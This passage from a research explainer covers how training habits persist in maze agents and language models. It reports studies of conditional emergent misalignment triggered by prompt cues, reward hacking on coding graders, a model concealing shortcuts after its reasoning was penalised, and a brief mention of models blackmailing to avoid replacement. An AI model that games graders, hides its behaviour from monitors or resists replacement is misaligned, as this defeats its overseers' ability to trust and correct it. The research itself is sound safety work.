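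The advantage of retraining a network from scratch depends on what the new training data contain. Image classifiers often rely on texture, such as fur, more than on shape. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several ways to change this, including an earlier method from Geirhos and colleagues, who had repainted a large set of photographs so that texture no longer revealed the object. The table shows how often each network classified images by shape when shape and texture conflicted, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

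| Training | Decisions by shape | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary, then last layer on repainted | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Repainted only, from scratch | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both kinds, from scratch | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Both kinds, then ordinary again | 20.5% | 76.8% |

Starting from scratch made a large difference only when texture was useless throughout training. A network trained from scratch on both kinds of images relied on texture nearly as much as one with only its last layer retrained. Further training on ordinary photographs then fully restored the preference for texture. Developers who break a habit and later resume ordinary training can expect the same risk, because the old means works again.

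The maze results also suggest that partial decorrelation leaves some of the habit in place even when it is present from the start of training. Besides the agent they studied closely, Mini and colleagues looked at others trained from scratch with the cheese scattered over larger areas around the corner, up to 15 by 15 squares of a 25-by-25 grid. All of them were still less likely to take the cheese the farther it was from the corner. Heading toward the corner was still a useful start in training, so training did not push any of these agents to lose the tendency entirely.

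## When does the agent learn a narrower proxy or a habit tied to a context?

If designers move the cheese in some training mazes, a mouse can collect all the reward without learning to pursue cheese, as long as it behaves differently in mazes like those. Suppose the designers build the unusual mazes with a separate program that happens to draw the floor grey instead of white and always puts the cheese within five moves of the mouse's starting square. At least three policies then earn the full reward in training. The mouse may go to the cheese wherever it is. It may go to the corner unless the cheese is near its starting square, which is a narrower proxy than the corner alone. Or it may go to the corner unless the floor is grey, which is a context-gated habit, meaning one that is suppressed in some contexts and still active in others.

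The table shows what each mouse does in the two kinds of training maze and in three test mazes, where the cheese is off the route to the corner.

| Maze | Mouse that pursues the cheese | Corner, unless the cheese is near | Corner, unless the floor is grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: white floor, cheese in the corner | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| Training: grey floor, cheese near the start | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
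| Test: white floor, cheese far away | Gets the cheese | Waits in the corner | Waits in the corner |
| Test: white floor, cheese near the start | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Waits in the corner |
| Test: grey floor, cheese far away | Gets the cheese | Waits in the corner | Gets the cheese |

A white maze with distant cheese distinguishes a mouse that has learned the intended goal from one that has learned either substitute, the narrower proxy or the habit tied to a context. The last two mazes show which substitute a mouse has learned, but each can reveal only one of them. If designers tested distant cheese only on grey floors, they would approve a mouse whose habit returns on white floors.

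Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a distinguishing level relative to a particular proxy, so a maze can expose one proxy and not another. The grey mazes expose a mouse that always goes to the corner, but however many the designers add, the share of levels that distinguish either of the two substitutes from the intended goal stays at zero.

### Success on some squares

Scattering the cheese over the whole maze in principle eliminates the rule about nearby cheese, but a mouse that ignores cheese on some squares may still get almost all the reward. Suppose the cheese is in a random place in 10% of training mazes, and the mouse fetches it from nine squares out of ten. The mouse misses the reward in a tenth of those mazes, or 1% of all training mazes. If the cheese were always on one of the ignored squares after deployment, the mouse would get no reward.

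Abdel Sadek and colleagues found partial success of this kind when they mapped results for 122 cheese positions in their corner maze. The agent succeeded on more squares as the share of distinguishing levels rose, and as the researchers moved from randomly drawn mazes to more advanced adversaries.

A mouse that ignores the cheese still picks it up when it lies on the mouse's route to the corner, so some successes are weak evidence that the mouse is seeking the cheese. In a 13-by-13 grid, that route might cover 15 of the 122 squares. The mouse's behaviour is evidence that it responds to the cheese only if it succeeds with the cheese on clearly more squares than that.

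The failures are ambiguous as well, because a mouse that misses the cheese may have gone to the corner, or it may have headed for the cheese and got stuck in a part of the maze it seldom had to cross in training. To tell these apart, researchers can record where the mouse ends up and check whether a mouse trained only on scattered cheese fails on the same squares. Across all the test mazes, agents trained on few distinguishing levels usually reached the corner, so many of the failures probably occurred because the agents were still drawn to it. Each map covers one wall layout and one of the eight agents trained in that setting, and another agent might fail on different squares.

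The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied came close to following the rule "go to the corner, unless cheese is nearby".

Regret-based training has an advantage against narrower proxies because the mouse's regret on a neglected square stays high even when few such squares remain. An adversary can expose a habit tied to a context in the same way only if it can change that context. In the grey-floor example, an adversary that could move the cheese but not recolour the floor would depend on the generator to produce a white maze with the cheese out of place.

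### Bad behaviour behind a coding prompt

The clearest evidence on habits tied to a context comes from language models. In a finding known as emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code without warning the user may also begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

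One remedy is to mix the insecure code with harmless conversations. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on these mixtures and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction resembles the coding examples but is harmless. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

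| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Standard questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, GPT-4o looked well behaved even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When the prompt included the coding instruction, cutting that share from 90% to 20% changed the model's behavior little.

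The insecure code looked nothing like the harmless conversations, so the format was an obvious cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the harmful and harmless examples nearly alike. They used recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When a user asked about making a quick buck, 4.3% of answers were misaligned if the question specified "in the maritime industry", and none were otherwise. Because the format no longer separated the two kinds of example, the model's behaviour came to depend on the subject instead.

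A small calculation shows how mixing could have this effect. Let $u$ be a model's tendency to misbehave in any context and $c$ an extra tendency when a coding cue is present, so the total is $u$ in conversation and $u + c$ in code. Training on insecure code alone pushes $u + c$ towards 1. If both start at zero and training adjusts them equally, each ends at 0.5, and the model misbehaves in conversation too. Harmless conversations in the mixture push $u$ back to 0, and the insecure code then pushes $c$ up to 1. The proportions of the mixture affect how quickly training reaches these values, but not the values themselves. To lower $c$, the training would need good examples that contain the coding cue.

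Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division into unconditional and conditional tendencies. Real models don't match the calculation exactly, and the remedies also reduced misbehaviour somewhat when the cue was present. On one question, about what the model would wish for, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code rose beyond a certain point.

### Harmless training afterwards

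The calculation is less accurate when the harmless examples come after the insecure code. It predicts that they would bring $u$ to 0 and leave $c$ at 0.5, because none of them contains the coding cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

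Three fine-tuned copies gave 2,400 answers to eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers, all to the same two questions. The context still made a difference, but the later training removed nearly all the bad behaviour in both contexts.

The mixture is still the closer parallel to decorrelating training, because a mouse usually continues to meet ordinary mazes, where going to the corner is rewarded, alongside the mazes meant to correct the habit. Its training can therefore maintain the habit in one context while suppressing it in another. When the harmless conversations came afterwards, the model saw no more insecure code, so nothing reinforced the old behaviour.

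### Answers the model wrote itself

Some developers tie a behaviour to a context on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave that way only when given such an instruction. The instruction, or something like it, may later bring the behaviour back.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. They then asked it the eight unrelated questions under the same instruction. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself (on-policy data). The version trained on on-policy data also behaved well under similar or opposite instructions. On-policy data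 also helped a DeepSeek model substantially, but not the smaller Qwen3-32B.

Written reasoning reduced the effect further. A DeepSeek model trained on another model's wrong answers gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when given the instruction used in training. The rate was 3.1% when the other model reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. It was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers, so most of the improvement did not require training on the reasoning itself.

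All of these experiments fine-tuned models on examples. None used reinforcement learning with changed payoffs, in which a model tries a familiar means, no longer earns reward for it and learns from the failure. The on-policy results are the closest evidence for that case, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts. They give some reason to expect weaker gating under reinforcement learning.

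### Safety training that worked in chats

A difference in behaviour between contexts can also survive reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment, reported by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, that used the coding environments in which Anthropic trains its models. The models learned reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts without doing the task) and then showed misaligned behaviour in other tests. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts, rewarding the kind of answers people prefer.

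After safety training, the models' misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they carried out tasks as agents. If a model had misbehaved in 10% of such tasks before the training, it would still have done so in up to 7% afterwards. The training rewarded better behaviour in chats and did not require the improvement to carry over to work with tools and files. MacDiarmid and colleagues called the result context-dependent misalignment.

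The 70% is the highest figure from several tests, and the misalignment that precedes it does not always appear. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the experiment with openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat but became more broadly misaligned only in some cases.

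MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Their models trained on their own attempts and reasoned throughout, which may be why the method worked better than in most of the fine-tuning experiments. But they tested the models without the training instruction, so the figure does not measure how the models would behave if a similar instruction appeared during deployment.

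### Training on the written reasoning

Training can also hide a behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and was not part of any released model. If such pressure makes mentioning a shortcut unrewarding, a model can still get reward by taking one without mentioning it.

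Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features typical of shortcuts also became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The model was still taking shortcuts, and the evidence suggests that it was taking more of them.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, and the openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. Open discussion fell much more, by 61%, but that figure counts words associated with shortcuts, so the model may often have gone on mentioning a shortcut in fewer or vaguer words.

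Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

Designers risk penalising a sign of the habit instead of the habit itself. In an ordinary distinguishing maze, a mouse that goes to the corner misses the cheese whether or not anybody notices. If a supervisor instead deducted reward on seeing the mouse turn towards the corner, the mouse could still go there without losing reward by taking a route the supervisor did not recognise. Google's result also limits what researchers can learn by reading a model's reasoning, because once training has penalised certain statements, their absence is poor evidence that the behaviour has gone.

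### Making the context a poor guide

Designers can prevent a habit from becoming tied to a cue by making the cue useless for predicting when the habit fails. In the grey-floor example, they would use grey and white floors equally often, both when the cheese is in the corner and when it is elsewhere. A mouse that used the floor's colour would then do no better than one that ignored it.

A few exceptions may not be enough to remove a habit tied to a context. Suppose 10% of mazes have displaced cheese, and one in ten of these has a white floor. A mouse that goes to the corner only on white floors loses reward in just 1% of all mazes. In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training on randomly drawn mazes overcame the plain corner habit only when about 10% of them had displaced cheese, so 1% might well be too little to overcome the white-floor habit. It is safer to make ordinary and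 distinguishing levels with the same program and change only what makes the means fail.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close to this in their corner task. Their two generators scattered walls at the same density and differed mainly in where they put the cheese. The ordinary generator placed the cheese in the corner first, so that square never had a wall. The other generator put a wall there in about a quarter of mazes. A mouse could in principle have learned to look for the cheese only when it saw a wall in the corner, but it would still have failed in most of the other three quarters.

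Their keys task offered a much better cue, because the numbers of keys and chests (3 and 10, or 10 and 3) always showed which kind of maze it was. An agent might have learned to compare its keys with the chests left to open, as the designers would want, or it might have learned a separate routine for each kind of maze. The tests used the same two combinations, so the scores are consistent with either. A maze with ten keys and ten chests would be more informative, because every key is useful there, and an agent that treats ten keys as a signal to stop collecting would leave chests unopened for longer than necessary.

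The agent should still treat keys differently in different mazes, but based on whether a chest needs one, not on a feature that merely accompanied surplus keys in training.

### Testing across contexts

Tests drawn from the same source as the corrected training levels can't detect a habit that is suppressed only in levels of that kind. Designers should therefore test the agent with and without each feature that marked the corrected levels, in combination with the others. Ten such features give 1,024 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. But designers who built the levels know how they differ from ordinary ones and can start by testing those differences.

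An earlier study found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That result did not hold when the context changed. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained this way the standard questions, but presented the questions as material for a class. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never when the questions came without that framing.

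The cue that brings a behaviour back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. Every example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked the trained models for their names, in the answer format of the 90 examples. Without an instruction, most of the models never or almost never answered "Hitler", but with the training instruction they nearly always did. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that means the opposite of the original but shares several words with it.

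Copies of a model with the same training can also respond differently to the same cue. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of answers. Testing one copy may therefore miss a cue that affects another, so developers have to test the copy they intend to use.

Detecting rare lapses takes many trials, even after a tester has found the right cue. If a model gives misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in some context, a sample of 100 answers has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one misaligned answer.

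## Can an agent learn in general to drop a strategy that has stopped working?

The training described so far corrects particular habits by adjusting a network's weights, the connection strengths that determine its behaviour. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese outside the corner may still be helpless when some other strategy fails. Designers could instead train an agent on many tasks that require different strategies, so that it learns to find out during each task which one works and to switch when it stops working. After training, the agent's weights would stay fixed and only its memory of the current task would change.

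Rats can get better at dropping a strategy that has stopped working. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* describes an experiment by Brunswik, who trained 48 rats in a T-shaped maze where one arm always held the reward until he switched it to the other. He made the first switch after 24 runs, the second after another 16, and then one every eight runs. The rats made a burst of errors after each switch, but they adjusted to later switches in fewer runs.

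### Learning how to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning trains artificial agents in a similar way. Two groups published closely related versions in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Training repeats three steps:

1. The algorithm draws a task at random and clears the agent's memory. The agent does not know the task's payoffs.
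2. The agent acts in the task, often for several attempts, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next.
3. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole task.

The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,s_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $M$ for a task drawn from the distribution $\rho$, and $H$ for the number of moves in all attempts at the task together. The policy can depend on everything that has happened in the task so far. Because the sum covers all the attempts, a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if it reveals something useful. In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, a target stays in the same place in a maze for several attempts, so an agent that searches thoroughly at first can go straight to the target later.

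Both groups used recurrent networks, which pass a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. The hidden state has to record what the agent did and whether it was rewarded, so the network receives its last action and last reward as inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown chances of reward. Without the reward input, the agent did no better than chance.

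The trained network contains a learning method that can differ from the algorithm that trained it. With five arms and 100 choices, Duan and colleagues' agent collected 78.7 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method. With 50 arms and 500 choices, the agent collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index after training to imitate it, so the weakness was in the reinforcement learning algorithm, not the network.

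### How many losses should it take?

If training succeeds completely, the agent behaves like an optimal agent that knows the distribution of training tasks but not which task it is in (*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One can therefore calculate how long it would persist with a failing strategy.

Suppose one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after each choice there is a 5% chance that they swap without any visible sign. An agent that knows arm A was good on the last choice is 95% confident in A now. Let $b$ be its confidence in A and $p$ the chance of a swap. If A fails to pay, the agent first applies Bayes' rule and then allows for a swap, as in the model of reversal learning in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*:

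$$\bar b = \frac{0.2\,b}{0.2\,b + 0.8\,(1-b)}, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = (1-p)\,\bar b + p\,(1-\bar b).$$

One loss lowers the agent's confidence that A is better from 95% to about 83%, and allowing for a possible swap lowers it to 79%. A second loss lowers it to about 49%, so the agent should switch to B. Switching now gains little, because B pays with a probability of about 0.505 and A with about 0.495. But the agent has no reason to wait, since both arms give equally good information about which one is better.

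The table repeats the calculation for agents trained with less frequent swaps. Each agent starts out certain that A was good on the last choice, then loses on A repeatedly.

| Chance of a swap in training | Before any loss | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 49% | switched | | |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 54% | 23% | switched |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% | 75% | 42% |

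An agent trained with a 1% chance of a swap waits for four losses, and one trained with 0.1% waits for five. Either agent will still react slowly in a setting where swaps are more common, because its expectations are stored in weights that no longer change. An agent can persist much longer if the arms never swap during a training task. Each win then multiplies the odds in favour of A by four and each loss divides them by four, so an agent with ten more wins than losses on A needs more than ten losses in a row before it prefers B.

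Frequent swaps in training can also teach an agent to switch too soon. A good arm fails twice in a row 4% of the time, so an agent that has learned to switch after two losses will sometimes abandon an arm that still works.

### Reversals and two-step choices

Trained networks can adjust how long they persist with a choice to how quickly payoffs change. Wang and colleagues gave an agent two arms whose payoffs changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The agent could tell which kind of episode it was in only from the rewards. When they fitted a standard learning model to its choices, they found that its effective learning rate was higher when payoffs changed quickly. The agent also lost less reward than a conventional learner with the best fixed learning rate.

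In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained networks and mice on the same reversal task. Two spouts supplied water with different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.1, and the probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. After training, the networks shifted their choices towards whichever side had recently given water, even though their weights stayed fixed during each 500-trial session. Water also stayed at a spout until collected, so a neglected spout became more likely to have some. The networks learned to use this by alternating between spouts, but the mice apparently did not use it.

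Blocking connections from strengthening in one region of the mice's brains slowed their improvement across sessions, but expert mice could still adjust within a session. This fits the proposal in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) that slow changes in the brain's connections create a faster learning process in its ongoing activity.

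Wang and colleagues' 2016 agent also did well on a version of the two-step task, the kind of task Gillan and colleagues used to tell planners from model-free learners. This version had two states in place of the boxes. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state varied between episodes. When an action led to its less usual state and a reward followed, the agent tended to switch actions, as a planner would, even though a model-free algorithm had trained the network.

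But the links between actions and states were the same in every training episode, so the network could have learned a fixed rule for each combination of state and reward, without working out consequences as it chose. The researchers note that the pattern is open to other interpretations. A more informative test of habits would be to change those links as well and see whether the agent copes.

Later researchers extended the approach to far more varied tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in a huge range of generated three-dimensional worlds and games. AdA has a large attention-based memory, which it keeps when the world resets between attempts, and a curriculum selects its training tasks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reports that such agents adapt to new problems as fast as people or faster, but that this takes thousands of different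 training tasks and much more training beforehand.

### Do language models persist too long?

A language model's memory of a task is the text in its context window, including its earlier actions and their results. It can adapt to that text without any change to its weights, even if nobody trained it specifically to handle reversals. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a 2026 survey, argues that good performance alone does not prove such adaptation, because a model may only be recognising a familiar task. Researchers need to change the payoffs and check whether the model changes its behaviour in response.

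*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model 200 runs of 100 choices between two arms. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models usually settled on one and stayed with it. At the least random settings, Gemini and DeepSeek switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Staying did not reduce their expected rewards, since no strategy could do better. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, GPT-4.1 earned about 73 rewards at the same settings, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better arm.

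The learning model that the researchers fitted suggests that an agent might keep choosing its usual arm after a reversal. The model gives an untried arm a value of zero, and losses push the usual arm's value towards zero but never below it. If the usual arm is worth 0.75 and then loses ten times in a row, the model would still choose it about 60% of the time with a learning rate of 0.2, which is within the range they estimated. The experiment included no reversal, so this is only a prediction.

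Results on actual reversals are mixed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model built to imitate participants in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options that were rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, with the rates swapped after 50 choices. Centaur shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched, although its training data included a task with several reversals. In a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, most of a language model's mistakes came from continuing to use the old rule (*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, 2025).

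*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) found much faster switching. In some sessions, both language models and people fell to nearly zero accuracy when the context changed, then recovered after a single error. However, the researchers had selected these sessions because accuracy was above chance right after the first error, which partly explains the fast recovery. The result shows that models can switch after one error, but not how reliably they do.

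Models also differ in how readily they give up a goal for a better one. In a task that measured this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each of those 10 (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 2026). On average, GPT-5 was more persistent than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less persistent.

Time already spent on a dead end may itself encourage a model to continue. To test this, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, inserted either ten steps of unproductive searching or a neutral record of the same length and structure into a model's record of its own work. After the neutral records, eight of nine models always switched to a productive line of search. The dead ends reduced switching only slightly in most models, by 8 percentage points or less in six of the nine, but by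 15 points in Claude Opus 5, 17 in GLM-5 and 64 in Qwen3-Next. Telling the models that somebody else had done the searching made no detectable difference.

### When the tools change

Using software tools is closer to what developers want agents to do. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave models 28 tools with meaningless names, so they had to learn what each one did by trying it. Each run had five tasks, and seven of the tools exchanged names between tasks.

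The strongest models coped with the changes but used many more actions. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 runs both with and without the changes, but needed 194 actions per run with them and 116 without. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of runs with the changes and also needed about 70 more actions than without them. An agent could use fewer actions by exploiting the fact that the seven names are reassigned in a cycle. If the name that used to read files now runs a network test, the agent can try the old name of the network test next, and so on until it finds the file reader. With a complete and current map of the tools, an agent would need about four extra actions per task, whereas these two models used roughly 18 or 19. However, they had used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task, so their maps were incomplete.

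Toh and colleagues also counted calls to tool names that no longer did what they used to. Some of these calls are unavoidable, since the agent learns of a change only by trying the old name. Each task needs four tools and a quarter of all tools change, so about one such call per task is reasonable. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.9 per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.3 and Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.7. GPT-5.4 made only 0.8, but it tended to end the run early, so a low count does not always indicate flexibility.

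An agent also has to tell a changed tool from a temporary fault, because persisting with the same call helps with random faults but can hurt when the tool has changed. In another version, valid calls timed out 15% of the time, and the right response was to try again. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72% of timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B never did and so tended to discard correct beliefs. When the researchers combined timeouts, changing names and time limits, Claude Sonnet 5's outdated calls rose to 5.3 per task and it completed none of the runs.

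Written notes helped overall, but they can preserve outdated beliefs. With a permanent record of tools and procedures, Qwen 3.6 27B made 2.1 outdated calls per task instead of 3.7, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more than it did without one. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), another test with changing tools, addresses this by recording which tools each saved procedure depends on. When a tool changes, the system can update the procedures that use it and keep the rest. The best system on this test completed 42.3% of tasks.

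### Training language models to change course

Meta-reinforcement learning can teach a language model to use its failures better. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at the same problem and writes a reflection after each failure. Training credits the actions in one attempt with part of the reward from later attempts. With the default setting, a failed first attempt gets a credit of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds, and 0.36 if only the third does. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested.

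| Task | Training | Solved on first attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper, LaMer's model solved 54% of the problems it had failed at first, compared with about 6% for the ordinary model. Its first attempts were worse because it was exploring. Reflection achieved little without this training, since the untrained model solved only 9.8% of MineSweeper problems within three attempts. On two kinds of household task that were absent from its training, LaMer's model solved 81% and 50%, compared with 58% and 36% for the ordinary model. Training took about twice as long because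 the attempts had to run one after another.

However, the problems in these experiments did not change between attempts. The model learned to drop an approach that had just failed, which is easier than dropping one that has worked many times.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested the harder case. They took computer tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and changed something its solution relied on, without telling the agent. If the solution wrote a file to a certain directory, for example, they might make that directory read-only. The goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97% to 75%, and the average for seven models fell from 84% to 53%. These drops do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only changes that broke a known solution.

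The weaker models often detected a problem but did not act on it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance.

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of tasks and tested it on new ones.

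| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model more skilled but hardly more adaptable. Replacing half the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled its success on new changed tasks, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. Asking it to label each action, for instance as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, helped further. However, the same automated process had created the changes for both training and testing, and on a different set of tasks the success rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

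### What an adaptable agent can still get wrong

An agent cannot learn to doubt a means that never fails in training. If the coin is at the end of every CoinRun level, an agent with a memory can earn the full reward by running right, without using that memory. In the earlier calculation's terms, it begins 100% confident that the reward is at the end of the level, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a confidence of 100%. Designers still need training tasks in which the means fails. The hope is that failures of many other means will teach the agent to question this one too, but agents can also learn the pattern of their training tasks too closely. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of arms where one arm's payoff always revealed the other's. On arms with independent payoffs, these agents did worse than agents trained on independent arms.

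To adapt within a task, an agent also needs a sign of failure early enough to act on. Duan and colleagues' agent received its reward as an input after every move, but an agent at work often gets no such signal. People may never check whether its report was correct, or may check only weeks later. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it gets no reward, but the level is over before it can act on that. It could use the failure only if the next level counted as part of the same task and the agent's memory carried over.

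Even successful adaptation may be temporary. The algorithm clears the hidden state between tasks but keeps the weights that produced the initial, habitual response, so a mouse that learns to ignore the corner in one maze will head for it again at the start of the next. This may be harmless if checking the corner takes only a few moves, but not if the first mistake does serious harm.

An agent can change its tactics readily and still pursue the wrong goal, like a mouse that finds a new route to the corner when its usual one is blocked. Singh and colleagues tested only tactics, because each of their changes broke a method and left the goal the same. Reversal tasks come closer to testing the goal, because the agent has to give up an option that used to be rewarded. But an agent that relies on a reward signal may come to pursue the signal itself, much as Jia and Wu's models followed a printed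 number instead of answering the question. In Duan's and Wang's experiments, the signal was always the true reward, so an agent that pursued the signal would have behaved exactly like one that pursued the intended goal.

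## Does the effect reach means that never appeared in training?

Designers can make a means fail in training only if they or a search program have found a situation in which it fails. After deployment, an agent will also have means available that nobody tested. How much the training helps with these depends partly on how similar they are to the means in training.

### Three distances

The case closest to training is a new instance of the same means, such as a coin in a new position. Designers can measure this transfer by keeping some positions out of training and using them only in the test. The CoinRun agents that saw randomly placed coins in 2% of levels had an easy test, because the test coins came from the same random distribution. Shah and colleagues' agent passed a harder one, collecting coins anywhere after training with them only in the last fifth of the level. Even this transfer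 can fail, as it did when KataGo kept losing to new rings after training against old ones.

A different means of the same family is further from what the agent met in training. A coding agent that no longer edits its test files might still write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Both exploits fool the grader, the program or model that decides the reward, but they involve different actions. To measure this kind of transfer, researchers have to keep a whole kind of exploit out of training and use a model capable of it, since an incapable model would not use the exploit anyway. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a model with 4 billion parameters that was too weak to study, partly for this reason. Researchers should compare the trained model with one that had the same training but no penalty, and test both with the training algorithm off.

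Unrelated means are the furthest from those seen in training. For example, a model that has stopped fooling graders might or might not also stop blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. A drop in blackmail would be the best evidence that the model had learned something general, provided it still did ordinary tasks as well as before, because a model that had merely become timid or less able would also blackmail less.

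### Why nothing guarantees transfer

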